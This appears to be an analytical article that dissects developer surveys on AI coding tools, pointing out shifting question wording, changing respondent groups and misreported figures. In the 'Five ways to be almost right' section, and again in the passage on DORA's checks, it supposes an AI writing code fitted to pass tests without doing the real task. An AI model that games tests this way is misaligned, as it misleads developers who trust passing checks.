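The table of trust answers very probably covers only respondents who use AI, although it is labeled "All Respondents". If 83% of respondents use AI and non-users were as likely to answer the trust question, about 17% of the 14,304 answers, or about 2,400, would come from non-users. Only 74 people chose "not sure" or "I do not use AI tools". Even counting everyone who distrusted AI for most tasks as a non-user would bring the total to 12.8%, still below 17%.

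The numbers also fit if Stack Overflow asked only AI users. If 14,304 people were 83% of those who answered the question on AI use, about 17,200 people answered it. That is plausible, because 16,664 answered a question about where they look for answers and 18,876 answered one about job satisfaction. Stack Overflow's public repository has a file that sets out which respondents see which questions, and the final version should show whether it asked only AI users.

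However, the 2026 survey counted users differently. Our World in Data explains that Stack Overflow used to ask whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in their "role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used. A programmer who never uses AI for code but asks a chatbot to draft emails now counts as a user. A list of tools may also remind people of ones they would otherwise have forgotten. These changes could explain part of the rise in use from 79% to 83%.

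The definition of a professional developer changed too. Until 2025, respondents described themselves as developers by profession. Stack Overflow has dropped that question, and Our World in Data instead counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. The new definition could include a scientist who programs all day and leave out a senior developer who mostly reviews other people's code.

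Skipped questions are a further problem, because the results would overstate trust if people who dislike AI were more likely to skip the questions about it. In *Stack Overflow 2026 Developer Survey is live* (2026), a discussion on a Rust programming language forum, several people objected to how much of the survey was about AI. One spent 50 minutes on it, and another finished in under ten by skipping questions.

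Stack Overflow also confused the groups in its own summary, writing on the results site that 80% of this year's respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. The detailed figures show 31% using it for four hours or more, 24% for two to four and 26% for one to two, which comes to 81%. But as Antipov notes, these are shares of the 10,926 people who use AI daily, not of all respondents.

### Is favourability rising?

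The question on favourability changed less. Stack Overflow kept a scale from very favourable to very unfavourable, and the total share of favourable answers rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026. The share answering "very favorable" rose much more, from 22.9% to 31.6%. The company had renamed the next answer from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose "very favorable" instead without changing the total much.

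A bigger problem is that the 2025 and 2026 figures probably cover different groups. The 2026 question drew 14,428 answers, nearly the same number as the trust question, so Stack Overflow probably asked only AI users again. The 2025 figure included people who had ruled out AI. Without them it was about 69% to 71%, so the 2026 figure of 62% is a fall of seven to nine points. The broader definition of a user, or a different mix of respondents, might account for some of that fall, but the evidence for a rise is still weak.

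Stack Overflow reported that 71% of daily users were favourable. If all 10,926 of them answered the question, only about a third of the other 3,500 people were favourable. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many daily users take part, and it could rise just because more people who already like AI answer the survey.

### Learning with AI

Stack Overflow also ran two smaller "pulse surveys", each on a single topic, before the main survey opened in June. The February survey was about learning and had almost 900 respondents. Stack Overflow designed it with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so has an interest in the subject. *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 64% used AI to learn, up from 44% in 2025. But lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI, named by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users.

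These figures don't measure distrust in AI code. Wrong explanations are a particular problem for learners, who may not know enough to spot them. An experienced programmer might happily let AI write familiar code but avoid it when the subject is unfamiliar.

According to the same article, 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. These figures are part of a breakdown that Stack Overflow left out of its main 2025 results. Daily users were 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so they accounted for about 23.1 and 5.3 percentage points of the 32.7% of all respondents who trusted AI. The remaining 4.3 points came from occasional users and non-users.

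If all of those points came from occasional users, 41.7% of all users trusted AI. If occasional users and non-users trusted it equally often, about 38% of all users did. The share could be lower only if non-users trusted AI more than occasional users did, which is unlikely. Trust among users therefore probably fell by one to five points from its 2024 level of 43.0%, a narrower range than the one to seven points that the overall results allow.

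### Agents under supervision

The April survey was about AI agents. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026) invited readers to take it and asked whether they still had a human in the loop or merely oversaw "a bot that's doing the driving". People with no interest in agents had little reason to respond.

In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of about 1,100 respondents used agents at work, compared with 31% in the 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The increase is far too large to be due to chance, though the survey's topic may have inflated it.

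Most respondents supervised their agents. Some 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. This resembles the conditional trust in the main survey, but both results rely on self-reports from visitors to the same website, so they are not independent evidence of what developers do.

Worries about agents seem to have eased. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were concerned about accuracy fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026, and the share for security and privacy fell from 56% to 44%. Part of this may again reflect who answered, since daily users are somewhat less worried than others and there were far more of them in April. The figures contradict what Stack Overflow wrote two months later when inviting developers to its main survey, which was that their concerns about AI code had grown.

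## What does the "almost right, but not quite" complaint measure?

When Stack Overflow asked developers in 2025 what had gone wrong for them with AI tools, 66% ticked "almost right, but not quite" solutions, a figure the company misstated in its announcement. The company cited this complaint as a cause of the fall in trust. The figure shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often AI tools make such mistakes or how much harm those mistakes do.

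### What people ticked

Stack Overflow asked people to select all the problems or frustrations they had encountered when using AI tools, and 31,476 people answered. The last column of the table shows what each option's share would be among regular users if only they had ticked it.

| Problem or frustration | All who answered | Regular users, at most |
|---|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66% | 86% |
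| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2% | 59% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% | – |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20% | 26% |
| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% | 21% |
| Other (write in) | 11.6% | 15% |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4% | 5% |

People who don't use AI tools could answer this question, as they could the trust question that year, so 66% probably understates the share of users who have met the problem. Of the respondents, 23.5% said they weren't regular users. If everyone who ticked "almost right" was among the other 76.5%, the share within that group was 86% (66 divided by 76.5).

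That is a maximum, because people could tick both boxes, and some may have stopped using AI regularly because its answers were only almost right. If everyone in the 23.5% had also ticked "almost right", that would leave 42.5 of the 66 points for regular users, or 56% of them. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, since people who rarely use a tool have fewer chances to be annoyed by it.

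Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "regularly" meant. In the same survey, 35.2% either did not use AI (21.5%) or used it monthly or less (13.7%), but only 23.5% ticked the box for irregular use, so some occasional users evidently left it blank.

About 3,650 people wrote in their own answer, which suggests the list missed some common complaints. It had no option for solutions that were plainly wrong, insecure or hard to maintain. A developer with one of these complaints could write it in or tick the nearest option, so the 66% may include some people whose tools did much worse than "almost right".

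### Ever, not how often

The question didn't specify a time period or a tool, so someone who had the problem once, two years earlier, with a chatbot they no longer use could tick the same box as someone who has it every hour.

This makes the result a poor guide to how reliable the tools are. Suppose a tool gives an almost-right answer to one request in 100, and a developer makes ten requests on each of 20 working days. If the mistakes occur at random, the chance of avoiding them in all 200 requests is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so about 87% of developers would encounter the problem within a month. If the tool failed on one request in ten, 88% would encounter it within two days. The second tool fails ten times as often, but after a year of regular use almost all users of either tool could report the problem in a survey.

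By the same reasoning, the share could rise because people use AI more. It could even rise because the tools improve, if answers that were once useless become nearly correct.

At least 14% of regular users did not tick "almost right", though at least some of them had probably received slightly wrong answers. People probably ticked the problems that bothered them and ignored or forgot the rest. If so, the result depends partly on their patience.

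We would have learned more from a rating scale. For Stack Overflow's *Tell us what you really, really… do not want to spend time* (2025), more than 800 developers rated parts of their job from 0 to 100, once for time spent and once for frustration. Work on their employers' private code scored 67 for time but only about 45 for frustration. Among coding tasks, writing new features was one of the most time-consuming and the least frustrating. The developers rated tasks, not the faults of AI tools, but the same format could distinguish frequent, minor faults from rare, serious ones.

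### Does "almost right" mean more debugging?

Stack Overflow says on its results page that almost-right solutions often lead to the second most common complaint, time-consuming debugging. That is plausible, but the published shares don't show how many respondents had both problems. The two shares add up to 111.2%. If the 4% who reported no problems ticked neither option, all of those answers came from the other 96%, so at least 15.2% of respondents ticked both. The overlap could be as high as 45.2%, if everyone who complained about debugging also complained about almost-right answers. The exact figure could be counted from the individual answers.

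Even people who ticked both may save time overall. If AI saves a developer an hour of writing and adds 20 minutes of debugging, the developer is 40 minutes ahead and can still truthfully tick the debugging option. In a separate question about the effects of AI agents, about 70% of those who answered agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific development tasks, and about 37% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code.

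### How 66% became 45%

Stack Overflow reversed the two main figures when it announced the 2025 results. It wrote that 45% of respondents cited almost-right solutions and that 66% were spending more time fixing "almost-right" code. The results page gives 66% for almost-right solutions and 45% for debugging. The announcement also contradicts itself, because it calls almost-right solutions the "number-one frustration" but gives a higher figure for another frustration. The company later republished the post as one of its ten best of the year, with the figures still reversed.

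The reversal understates the "almost right" complaint by 21 points and overstates the debugging complaint by as much. The second error is more misleading, since a reader would conclude that AI slows down two thirds of developers. The survey found that 45% had encountered more time-consuming debugging, and it did not ask about their total time.

The news article *Developer survey shows trust in AI coding tools is falling* repeated the 45% figure for almost-right solutions and described it as the answer to a question about developers' top frustration, although respondents did not rank their frustrations. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2025), Stack Overflow's research manager, Erin Yepis, correctly gave 45% as the figure for debugging but called it the top frustration, which it was not by any measure.

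Two other reports matched both percentages to the correct complaints. Waters's *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* repeated the announcement's 29% for trust, however, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* said developers spent more time debugging AI code "than they expected". The survey option reads only "more time-consuming", so respondents could have been comparing debugging AI code with debugging their own code, debugging a colleague's or writing the code from scratch.

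### No trend, and a weak explanation

Stack Overflow first asked about frustrations in 2025, so the responses can't link the complaint to a fall in trust since 2024. Its announcement also cited the 75% of respondents who said they would still ask a person for help when they don't trust AI's answers. But they were answering about a hypothetical future in which AI can do most coding tasks. Even a developer who trusts AI almost completely could choose that option, so the 75% isn't evidence of declining trust.

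The AI sections of Stack Overflow's 2026 announcement and results overview give no figure for the complaint. The detailed results may still include one, since the survey had 103 questions. That figure would not be directly comparable with the 66% from 2025, because in 2026 the company probably put its main AI questions only to people who use AI. Among current users in 2025, the share could have been as high as 84% (66 divided by 78.5). A 2026 figure of 75% might therefore look like a nine-point rise even if the complaint had become less common among users.

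### The other 66%

The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 66%, but for a different question. Stack Overflow asked what challenges people's "company/whole team" faced in using AI code assistants or generative AI tools. Of the 30,661 who answered, 66.2% selected distrust of the output or answers, and 63.3% said the tools lacked context about the codebase. About half as many selected missing policies (31.5%) or poor training (30.7%).

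The 2024 question was about a team's difficulties, so a respondent who trusts AI could select distrust because colleagues don't trust it. The two results together therefore don't prove that two thirds of developers distrust AI because two thirds find it almost right.

About 20,300 people ticked distrust as a challenge for their team, but only about 11,340 said in the same survey that they themselves distrusted the accuracy of AI output. Even if all of the 11,340 also ticked the team challenge, almost 9,000 others ticked it without saying that they distrusted the output. Some of them may have meant that nobody should trust AI without checking, which is more a reason for code review than a complaint about a tool.

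The 12.9% who said in 2024 that the tools "create more work" and the 45.2% who complained about debugging in 2025 were responding to different things, so the figures don't show that the burden more than tripled in a year. "More work" describes the overall effect on a team, while the debugging option covers one part of the job and ignores any time saved elsewhere.

### Five ways to be almost right

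"Almost right" can describe mistakes with very different causes. In the Python examples below, a hypothetical developer is building an online shop with an AI tool.

The first mistake is a missed edge case, an unusual input that the code does not handle. This function calculates a product's average rating:

```python
def average(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The code works for every product that has a rating, but for a new product with none, it divides by zero and the program stops with an error. The developer may not notice the bug until the shop adds a product.

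A tool may also invent a library call. A library is ready-made code that programmers reuse, and a language model can produce a plausible name for a function that the library does not contain:

```python
import json
prices = json.load_file("prices.json")
```

Python's json library has a load function but no load_file function. The mistake of calling load_file is usually easy to fix, because the program fails as soon as it reaches that line and the error message names the missing function.

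A misread requirement is harder to detect, since the code may run perfectly. Asked to remove duplicate customers, the tool might write:

```python
unique = {c.name: c for c in customers}.values()
```

The code keeps one customer for each name. If the developer wanted to merge customers with the same email address, the code will merge two different people called Maria Garcia. The request was vague, so the developer is partly responsible.

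Sometimes the code is reasonable but does not suit the rest of the project:

```python
total = price * 1.2  # add 20% sales tax
```

If the shop already stores its prices with tax included, customers will pay the tax twice. The line is correct by itself, and the tool could avoid the mistake only if it had information about how the shop stores prices. The 63.3% who complained in 2024 about missing context may have had this kind of problem in mind. Better documentation could help. In the survey that rated parts of the job, developers found learning a codebase one of the more frustrating tasks, and Stack Overflow attributed many of their frustrations to poor documentation, not necessarily to failures of AI. A tool working from the same poor documentation may make mistakes for the same reason.

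Finally, the tool may fit its solution to the tests. Suppose the shop has one discount code, SAVE10, and the tests check only that the program accepts it and rejects an empty box:

```python
def is_valid(code):
    return code != ""
```

Both tests pass, but a customer who types nonsense also gets the discount. A model might write this code to game the tests or because it misunderstood the task. Either way, the developer sees the same code and the same passing tests, and would have the same survey option to choose.

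## Why did DORA find distrust falling?

DORA's figures moved in the opposite direction from Stack Overflow's. The share of respondents who trusted AI output only "a little" or "not at all" fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while the share using AI at work rose from 76% to 90%. The fall in low trust is too large to be chance, since chance would rarely move these samples by more than about two points. But DORA reworded the trust question between the two years and probably also changed who answered the survey.

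### What DORA asked

In 2024, DORA asked how much people had trusted "the quality of the output from AI-generated code" in their development work over the previous three months. In 2025, it asked about "the quality of AI-generated output at work". DORA offered the same five answers in both years, but included "I don't know or NA" only in 2024.

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.9% | 7% |
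| A little | 27.3% | 23% |
| Somewhat | – | 46% |
| A lot | – | 20% |
| A great deal | – | 4% |
| Somewhat or more | about 61% | 70% |

DORA (2024) published only a bar chart without numbers for the three higher answers, so the 61% is 100% minus the shares who gave the two lower answers.

The new wording covers far more than code. In 2024, DORA asked about AI's role in 12 development tasks. The 2025 results cover 26 tasks, including note-taking, proofreading and managing a calendar. Among people whose jobs included each task, 71% used AI to write new code, 68% for literature reviews and 66% for proofreading. Someone who trusts AI to edit an email but not to write a function might have answered "a little" in 2024 and "somewhat" in 2025. In its 2025 summary, DORA still describes the 30% as having little or no trust in "the code generated by AI", although the question no longer mentioned it.

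Neither DORA's nor Stack Overflow's series on trust continues past 2025. Stack Overflow replaced its trust question in 2026. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced around the start of September that it would run no survey and publish no annual report this year. DORA plans to rely more on interviews and observation, which are faster. Circei runs Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The decision seems to have been fairly recent, since DORA (2025) was still telling visitors to its survey page in December to wait for the 2026 edition.

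### Where the 87.9% comes from

Some press coverage gave the impression that trust had collapsed. Under a heading about rising trust issues, TechTarget's *Google DORA* reported that 70% of respondents trusted AI output at least somewhat in 2025, "versus 87.9% in 2024". The same sentence reported that the share with low trust fell from 39.2% to 30%. Both changes can't be right, because if the share with low trust fell, the share who trusted AI output at least somewhat must have risen.

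The 87.9% that DORA described as having "some level of trust" in AI includes everyone except those who answered "not at all". DORA counted people who answered "a little" in this figure and, in the same sentence, in the 39.2% with little or no trust. The two figures therefore add up to 127.1%, and the excess over 100% is almost exactly the 27.3% who answered "a little".

When counted consistently, the share trusting AI at least somewhat rose from about 61% to 70%, and the share trusting it at least a little rose from 87.9% to 93%. TechTarget also quoted Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, on why 100% trust in AI would be wrong, and presented his comments as an explanation of a healthy adjustment in expectations. But DORA's figures don't show expectations being adjusted downwards.

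### Did the same kind of people answer?

DORA's figures for AI use in 2024 and 2025 measure different things, though DORA calls them "the same metric". The 76% for 2024 was the share of respondents who relied on AI for at least part of their daily work. The 90% for 2025 was the share who said yes when asked whether they used AI tools, and 5% of them then said that they did not rely on AI at all. Without them, the 2025 figure is about 86%, so on a measure closer to the old one, adoption rose by about ten points instead of fourteen. DORA also says in its summary that 95% of respondents rely on AI, but that figure is a share of AI users only.

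DORA doesn't say whether the 10% who don't use AI answered the trust question in 2025. The productivity results suggest they did not. Only 9% said AI had made no difference to their productivity, which is less than the share of non-users, who had little reason to give any other answer. The questionnaire also asks how current AI tools *could* affect productivity, which would suit non-users. If DORA skipped non-users on the trust question too, the 2025 trust figures cover only AI users.

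In 2024, developers who didn't use AI could probably answer the trust question, because the published questionnaire has no yes-or-no question that would have filtered them out. They could choose "I don't know or NA", and DORA evidently left those answers out of its percentages, which add up to 99.8% without them. But they could just as truthfully say that they had trusted AI-generated code "not at all" over the past three months.

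If non-users who gave this answer made up 5% of all 2024 respondents, low trust among everyone else would have been 36% (34.2 divided by 95), and the fall to 30% in 2025 would have been six points instead of nine. If they made up 10%, low trust among the rest would have been 32.4%, and the fall only about two points. The second case is extreme because it would mean that only 2% of AI users had no trust in 2024, compared with 7% in 2025. Still, part of the fall may come from DORA leaving out non-users in 2025, the same year that Stack Overflow began to include them.

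The samples may have differed in other ways. DORA had about 3,000 respondents in 2024 and 4,867 in 2025, so at least 1,800 or so of the 2025 respondents were new. Half of the AI users in the 2025 survey, or about 45% of all its respondents, said they had started using AI by about April 2024. Yet 76% of respondents to the 2024 survey, which DORA ran early that year, already relied on AI. Faulty memories and the change of measure may explain some of this gap of about 30 points, but its size suggests that the 2024 survey attracted an unusually large number of early adopters.

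### Why Stack Overflow's figures went the other way

Timing does not explain the disagreement. DORA collected its 2025 answers from June 13 to July 21, and Stack Overflow closed its survey on June 23, so the two surveys overlapped for eleven days. No obvious event in the following four weeks would have restored developers' trust.

The two scales do explain why DORA's respondents look more trusting in any one year. DORA's starts at no trust, while Stack Overflow's ran from distrust to trust, so the answers line up by position but not by meaning:

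| Position on the scale | Stack Overflow, 2025 | DORA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Highly trust: 3.1% | A great deal: 4% |
| Second | Somewhat trust: 29.6% | A lot: 20% |
| Middle | Neither trust nor distrust: 21.6% | Somewhat: 46% |
| Fourth | Somewhat distrust: 26.1% | A little: 23% |
| Lowest | Highly distrust: 19.6% | Not at all: 7% |

A developer who expects AI code to be right about 60% of the time might choose "somewhat" on DORA's scale, because they have some trust. On Stack Overflow's scale, the same developer might choose "somewhat distrust", because they can't depend on code that fails two times in five. DORA would count this person among the 70% who have confidence in AI output, and Stack Overflow would count them among the 46% who distrust it. The results almost agree at the top of the scales, where the answers mean nearly the same thing.

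But the scales can't explain why the trends differ, because each organisation used the same answer options in both years. The results conflict most clearly at the bottom of the scales, where Stack Overflow's "highly distrust" share more than doubled while DORA's "not at all" share fell from 11.9% to 7%. People who strongly distrust AI output would presumably choose the lowest answer on either scale, so if their share had doubled among developers in general, DORA should have seen an increase too.

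Most of the conflict between the two surveys comes from a change in which respondents Stack Overflow counted. It reported a ten-point fall in trust, but trust among its AI users probably fell by only one to five points. Trust rose by up to nine points in DORA's survey, though part of that rise may come from the new wording and the loss of non-users. Trust among developers who use AI may have changed very little.

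Respondents' jobs could explain some of what remains. DORA surveys engineering managers and senior executives as well as developers, and they may see faster delivery without having to find the bugs themselves. This would raise measured trust in both years, but it would explain an increase only if such people made up a larger share of respondents in 2025. AI use, at least, did vary by job in the 2024 report, with data scientists and machine-learning specialists the most likely to rely on AI and hardware engineers the least.

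Recruitment probably matters too. Stack Overflow found its respondents mainly among visitors to its own site, which competes with chatbots for programmers' questions. DORA advertised on Google's channels, among other places. Harvey and Park (2025) invited readers of Google Cloud's blog to take part in the survey. Their post, *Get better at getting better*, was filed under "AI & Machine Learning" and opened with "the fast-paced world of AI". People who read such posts may well be keener on AI than the average developer. DORA's interest in AI had also grown. Its report's title changed from "State of DevOps" to "State of AI-assisted Software Development", which the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) called a change of scope rather than a cosmetic one. A longer set of questions about AI might have discouraged people with little interest in it from finishing the survey.

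### What DORA links to higher trust

DORA's view of low trust has changed along with its figures. Its 2024 report called the lack of trust "surprising". *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025), DORA's guide for companies, calls low trust "concerning" because developers who distrust AI may miss out on productivity gains. By September 2025, DORA was calling doubts about AI output healthy. The guide's chapter on trust doesn't explain the change, because DORA had already published the same advice in an article in September 2024, long before the second survey.

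The guide's main evidence on productivity comes from Google's internal records. Researchers there found that developers who often accepted an AI tool's code suggestions submitted more changes and spent less time looking for information than those who rarely did, even after adjusting for factors such as job level, length of service and programming language. DORA concludes that "developers who trust gen AI more are more productive". But the records measure acceptance, and Baltes and colleagues criticise treating acceptance as trust. The kind of work could also explain the result. Someone writing routine code gets better suggestions, accepts more of them and finishes sooner, whether or not they trust the tool.

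DORA also recommends five ways for companies to raise trust, with uneven evidence behind them:

- **Publish a policy on acceptable use.** In DORA's survey, people who felt that their employer was open about its use of AI trusted AI more. Most of the people DORA interviewed could not say for certain whether their employer had a policy.
- **Strengthen code review and automated testing.** Developers who thought these checks were rigorous seemed to trust AI more, probably because they expected the checks to catch its mistakes.
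- **Give people time to practise.** Trust rose with exposure, and developers trusted AI more in their preferred programming language, where they could judge and correct its output.
- **Encourage use without forcing it.** Developers who controlled when and how AI stepped in had more trust in the tools.
- **Help developers picture their future role.** This rests on fears of job losses that people expressed in interviews and the survey, not on a measured link with trust.

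The evidence that openness increases trust in AI is weaker than it sounds. DORA's published 2024 questionnaire has only one statement on the subject: "I trust my organization to be transparent with how they plan on using AI". People who are trusting by nature would tend to agree with it and also to trust AI output, so the two answers could be correlated even if company policy had no effect on trust in AI.

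Higher trust is not always an improvement either. Better tests justify more trust because they make AI-written code safer to use. But DORA also suggests using AI in testing and review, and describes a "virtuous cycle" in which stronger checks build trust and trust encourages more use. If the AI that checks the code makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it, trust will rise without the code becoming more reliable. The same would happen if the AI wrote code that passed the tests without doing what they were meant to check.

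DORA's later advice on policy is in some tension with the guide's warning against pressuring developers. In 2025, DORA reported that the benefits of AI were greater in organisations with a "clear and communicated AI stance", and said that this supported its earlier recommendations. But it had tested whether a clear stance strengthened the link between AI adoption and results such as personal effectiveness, not whether it raised trust. One of the four items in its measure of a clear stance is how far people feel that they are expected to use AI, and the survey asked respondents how "mandatory" AI use feels. An organisation could therefore score higher by pressuring developers to use AI.

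A more basic limitation of all the survey links is that DORA's data are cross-sectional, meaning that they compare different people at one point in time. Suppose that developers who trust AI also use it more. Trust may lead them to use it, using it may build their trust, or both may result from something else, such as working on simple projects where AI does well. The survey would produce the same correlation in each case. Statistical adjustments can remove the influence only of things that DORA measured, such as experience. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow the same developers over time, or randomly assign some of them to training or a new policy and see whether their trust changed.

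In a note in the 2025 report, DORA says that it wrote of "effects" the year before and would now make "comparisons", to avoid giving false assurances about causes. The report's summary still says that AI adoption "improves" the speed of delivery, and the main chart is labelled "Estimated effect".

### More productive, less stable

DORA's respondents reported benefits from AI despite doubts about its output. In 2025, 85% said that AI had increased their productivity, though almost half of these chose "slightly". 59% said that AI had improved the quality of their code, 30% saw no difference and 10% thought the quality had got worse. If the same people answered the questions on trust and productivity, at least 15% of them had little or no trust in AI but still felt more productive, which is at least half of everyone with low trust.

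One explanation is that developers are used to working with unreliable material. In both years, people DORA interviewed compared AI output to answers on Stack Overflow. One recalled copying code from the site in its early days, only for things to "explode". Another said their company did not worry about pasted AI code because it had "so many layers to check it".

These gains are self-reported, and DORA cites an experiment in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. DORA's results on software delivery are less encouraging. In 2024, it estimated that a 25% increase in a person's AI adoption was associated with a 3.4% increase in code quality, but also with a 1.5% decrease in throughput, or how quickly changes reach users, and a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability, which worsens when releases break or need unplanned fixes. In 2025, greater adoption was associated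 with higher throughput, but delivery was still less stable.

These are also survey answers, but general enthusiasm does not easily explain the link with instability. An enthusiastic respondent may overrate both AI and their own code, but is unlikely to exaggerate how often releases fail.

Software delivery can get worse even when the code improves. In 2024, DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, so each release contains more changes. If every 100 lines of new code have a 5% chance of breaking something, and a team's typical release grows from 100 lines to 300, the chance of a failed release rises from 5% to 14% (1 − 0.95³). Even if better code cut the risk to 4% per 100 lines, 11.5% of releases would fail, more than twice the original rate.

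DORA found no evidence that unstable delivery did less damage where AI adoption was higher. It was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing some engineers' argument that failures matter less if AI lets a team fix them quickly.

These results provide little information about trust itself. In 2024, DORA measured adoption by how much people relied on AI in general and for six tasks. Its combined score for 2025 includes trust, but can't show whether unstable delivery is associated with trusting AI output or simply with using AI a lot. Analysing trust separately from reliance and use might show this, but DORA's results on delivery are only for the combined score.

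## What do the JetBrains and GitHub studies add?

JetBrains and GitHub have surveyed developers about AI since 2023, but their headline results include no equivalent of Stack Overflow's question on accuracy, so they can't be used to confirm or refute a fall in trust. JetBrains has asked mainly about worries and which tasks developers would hand over to AI, and GitHub mainly about benefits. Comparing these surveys with Stack Overflow's does show how much a question's format matters. When developers name their biggest worry, little more than a fifth choose faulty code, whereas two thirds ticked "almost right, but not quite" on Stack Overflow's select-all list.

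### JetBrains changed the question

In JetBrains' first results on AI, published in *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2023* (2023), 59% of programmers lacked trust in AI tools for security reasons, and 42% had ethical concerns. In addition, 28% said company policy limited their use of generative AI, and 19% believed that AI would become hostile to humans. The shares add up to 148%, so respondents could evidently agree with more than one statement.

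The 59% is more than twice the 27% who told Stack Overflow that year that they distrusted AI's accuracy. But "security reasons" can mean either that a tool sends private code to an outside company or that it writes code attackers can exploit, and only the second is about the output. A programmer at a bank may think AI code is excellent and still refuse to paste the bank's code into a chatbot.

A year later, JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2024* (2024) presented highlights from 23,262 developers. The AI questions covered tools, company policy, benefits and time saved, but not trust or concerns. JetBrains nevertheless wrote that fear of AI seemed to be diminishing. It cited the almost 80% of companies that either allowed outside AI tools to some extent or had no policy on them, compared with 11% that banned them completely. These figures describe employers' policies rather than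 developers' beliefs, and a company without a policy may not have written one yet.

The 2023 and 2024 percentages also seem to be based on different groups of respondents. In 2023, 77% of developers used ChatGPT, but in 2024 only 69% had ever tried it for coding and related work. The share who have ever tried a tool shouldn't fall below the share who used it a year earlier, so the questions or the people answering them must have changed. One likely reason is that only some respondents answered the AI questions in 2023. JetBrains' *Software Developers on AI* (2025) reports that over 17,000 of the more than 26,000 respondents did. The 59% may come from this smaller group too.

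In 2025 JetBrains asked about concerns in a new form. Krill (2025), in *85% of developers use AI regularly*, gives the shares for the top five:

| Concern about AI in coding, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Quality of the code | 23% |
| Limited understanding of complex code and logic | 18% |
| Privacy and security | 13% |
| Negative effect on developers' own skills | 11% |
| Lack of context awareness | 10% |

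The percentages for these concerns add up to 75%. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls them the "biggest concerns", so each respondent may have named only one. Respondents must have been able to choose more than one benefit, because the top five add up to 353%, led by greater productivity at 74%. The 74% and the 23% therefore don't show that three times as many developers see gains as see bad code.

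The drop from 59% in 2023 to 13% in 2025 for privacy and security also doesn't show that far fewer people were worried about them. Respondents in 2025 could name only one concern, so some who worried about privacy and security may have chosen code quality instead.

If each respondent gave only one answer, 51% named a weakness in the tools' ability (quality, understanding or context). The share who distrust the output could be higher or lower, because someone who trusts AI almost completely may still pick quality as the biggest remaining problem, and someone who thinks AI code is terrible may worry more about privacy.

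JetBrains also asked how developers felt about AI's growing role in society. Krill reports that 29% were hopeful, 22% excited, 17% anxious and 6% fearful. These feelings are an even less direct measure of trust in accuracy, since a developer might be anxious precisely because AI writes good code.

Another 15% of developers had not adopted AI tools in their daily work. *TypeScript on the rise, PHP matures*, from the German technology site heise online, says this was often because of concerns about data protection or quality. But JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025) leaves open whether the reason was scepticism, security or personal preference.

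None of these headline results repeats a question about trust or concerns in the same words, so they don't show a trend. The raw files might show one, but the 2025 JetBrains survey had 585 questions and showed each respondent only some of them, so anyone looking for a trend would have to check who saw each question as well as how JetBrains worded it.

### Keeping a task for yourself

In 2023, JetBrains also asked developers how likely they were to delegate various tasks to AI "in an ideal world where the performance of an AI assistant is humanlike". That condition was meant to set aside doubts about today's tools, so the tasks developers would keep are not necessarily the ones they don't trust AI to do now.

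Developers still wanted to write and understand code themselves. They would rather hand over writing comments, documentation, and tests, and searching for pieces of code. JetBrains's explanation is that people wanted to keep the work they enjoyed. Its researchers found a similar pattern when they asked 481 experienced developers in 71 countries related questions. These developers found writing tests and ordinary text most unpleasant, and most wanted to delegate those activities.

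In 2025 the tasks that developers were most likely to delegate were, in order:

1. Writing boilerplate (routine, repetitive code)
2. Searching the internet for development information
3. Converting code to other languages
4. Writing comments or documentation
5. Summarising recent changes

Developers in the JetBrains surveys preferred to stay in charge of complex or creative work such as debugging and designing an application's logic. Distrust may be part of the reason, because an error in the logic can do more damage than an error in a comment. But developers would keep much the same tasks if they were choosing the work they enjoy. They would readily delegate documentation in both years, but the other tasks JetBrains highlighted differed between the years.

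### JetBrains in 2026

The 2026 results so far cover use much more than trust. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In Stack Overflow's smaller April survey, only 59% used agents at work and 37% daily.

A gap of about 30 points is far too large to be chance, and agent use is unlikely to have grown that much in a few weeks. The surveys' methods may explain some of it, since JetBrains counted only professionals and weighted its results, and the two companies may have defined agents differently. The gap is also consistent with the suspicion that heavy AI users now visit Stack Overflow less and answer fewer of its surveys.

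The tools developers used also changed quickly, so even a trust question with identical wording would measure opinions of different products over time. The share of professionals using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the middle of the year. GitHub Copilot, the long-standing leader, fell from 29% to 21% over about a year.

JetBrains (2026) also asked professionals about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said that agents wrote about 47% of it entirely, and that they wrote about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% without any.

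These averages add up to 112%, possibly because respondents chose ranges such as 1%–20% instead of giving exact figures. A developer whose code was 98% agent-written, 1% assisted and 1% manual would choose 81%–99% once and 1%–20% twice. If JetBrains used the midpoint of each range, that developer's code would total 111%. Some people may also have overestimated. If the averages are scaled down to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

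Either figure is a measure of reliance. It doesn't reveal whether developers believed the code was right, or how much of it they checked.

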